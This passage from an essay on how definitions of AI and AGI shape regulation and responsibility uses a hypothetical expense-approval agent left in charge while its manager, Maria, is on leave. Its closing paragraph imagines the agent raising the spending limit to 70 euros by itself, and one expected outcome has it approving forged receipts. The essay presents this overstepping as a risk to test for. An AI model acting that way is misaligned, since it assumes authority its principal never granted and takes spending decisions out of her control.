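Once we know how well the agent follows a rule that its software has to show it every morning, whether it "learns" the rule is also a choice of definition. So is whether the chatbots of 2023 were AGI or merely "emerging" AGI. These choices still have consequences if governments write them into law. Mitchell warns that different definitions could change how a policy applies, and Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thinks no regulation could fit all of them. Scientific American adds that the choice of terms may affect who is responsible for what a system does, and lists the person who wrote the prompt among the candidates, so it might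 matter a good deal to Maria whether her sentence about expenses was a program.

Other disagreements are about what the system will do when nobody instructs it. Suppose Maria goes on leave for three months and puts the agent in charge of the desk. Taxi fares rise until most honest rides from the airport cost over 50 euros. An employee starts handing in receipts forged with an image generator, a trick the folder doesn't mention. Two people could agree about everything the agent has done so far and still expect different things from it next. One expects it to notice that the limit no longer serves its purpose, find another manager, and compare the suspicious receipts with older ones from the same shop. The other expects it to approve the forged receipts under 50 euros and send a growing number of taxi fares to Maria while she is away.

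Neither of them can win the argument by citing a definition. The firm could find out by testing the agent, preferably with a person checking the payments. It should decide beforehand what counts as success, because an agent can take too much initiative. An agent that raised the limit to 70 euros by itself would have understood what the rule was for, but it would also have assumed an authority that Maria never gave it.
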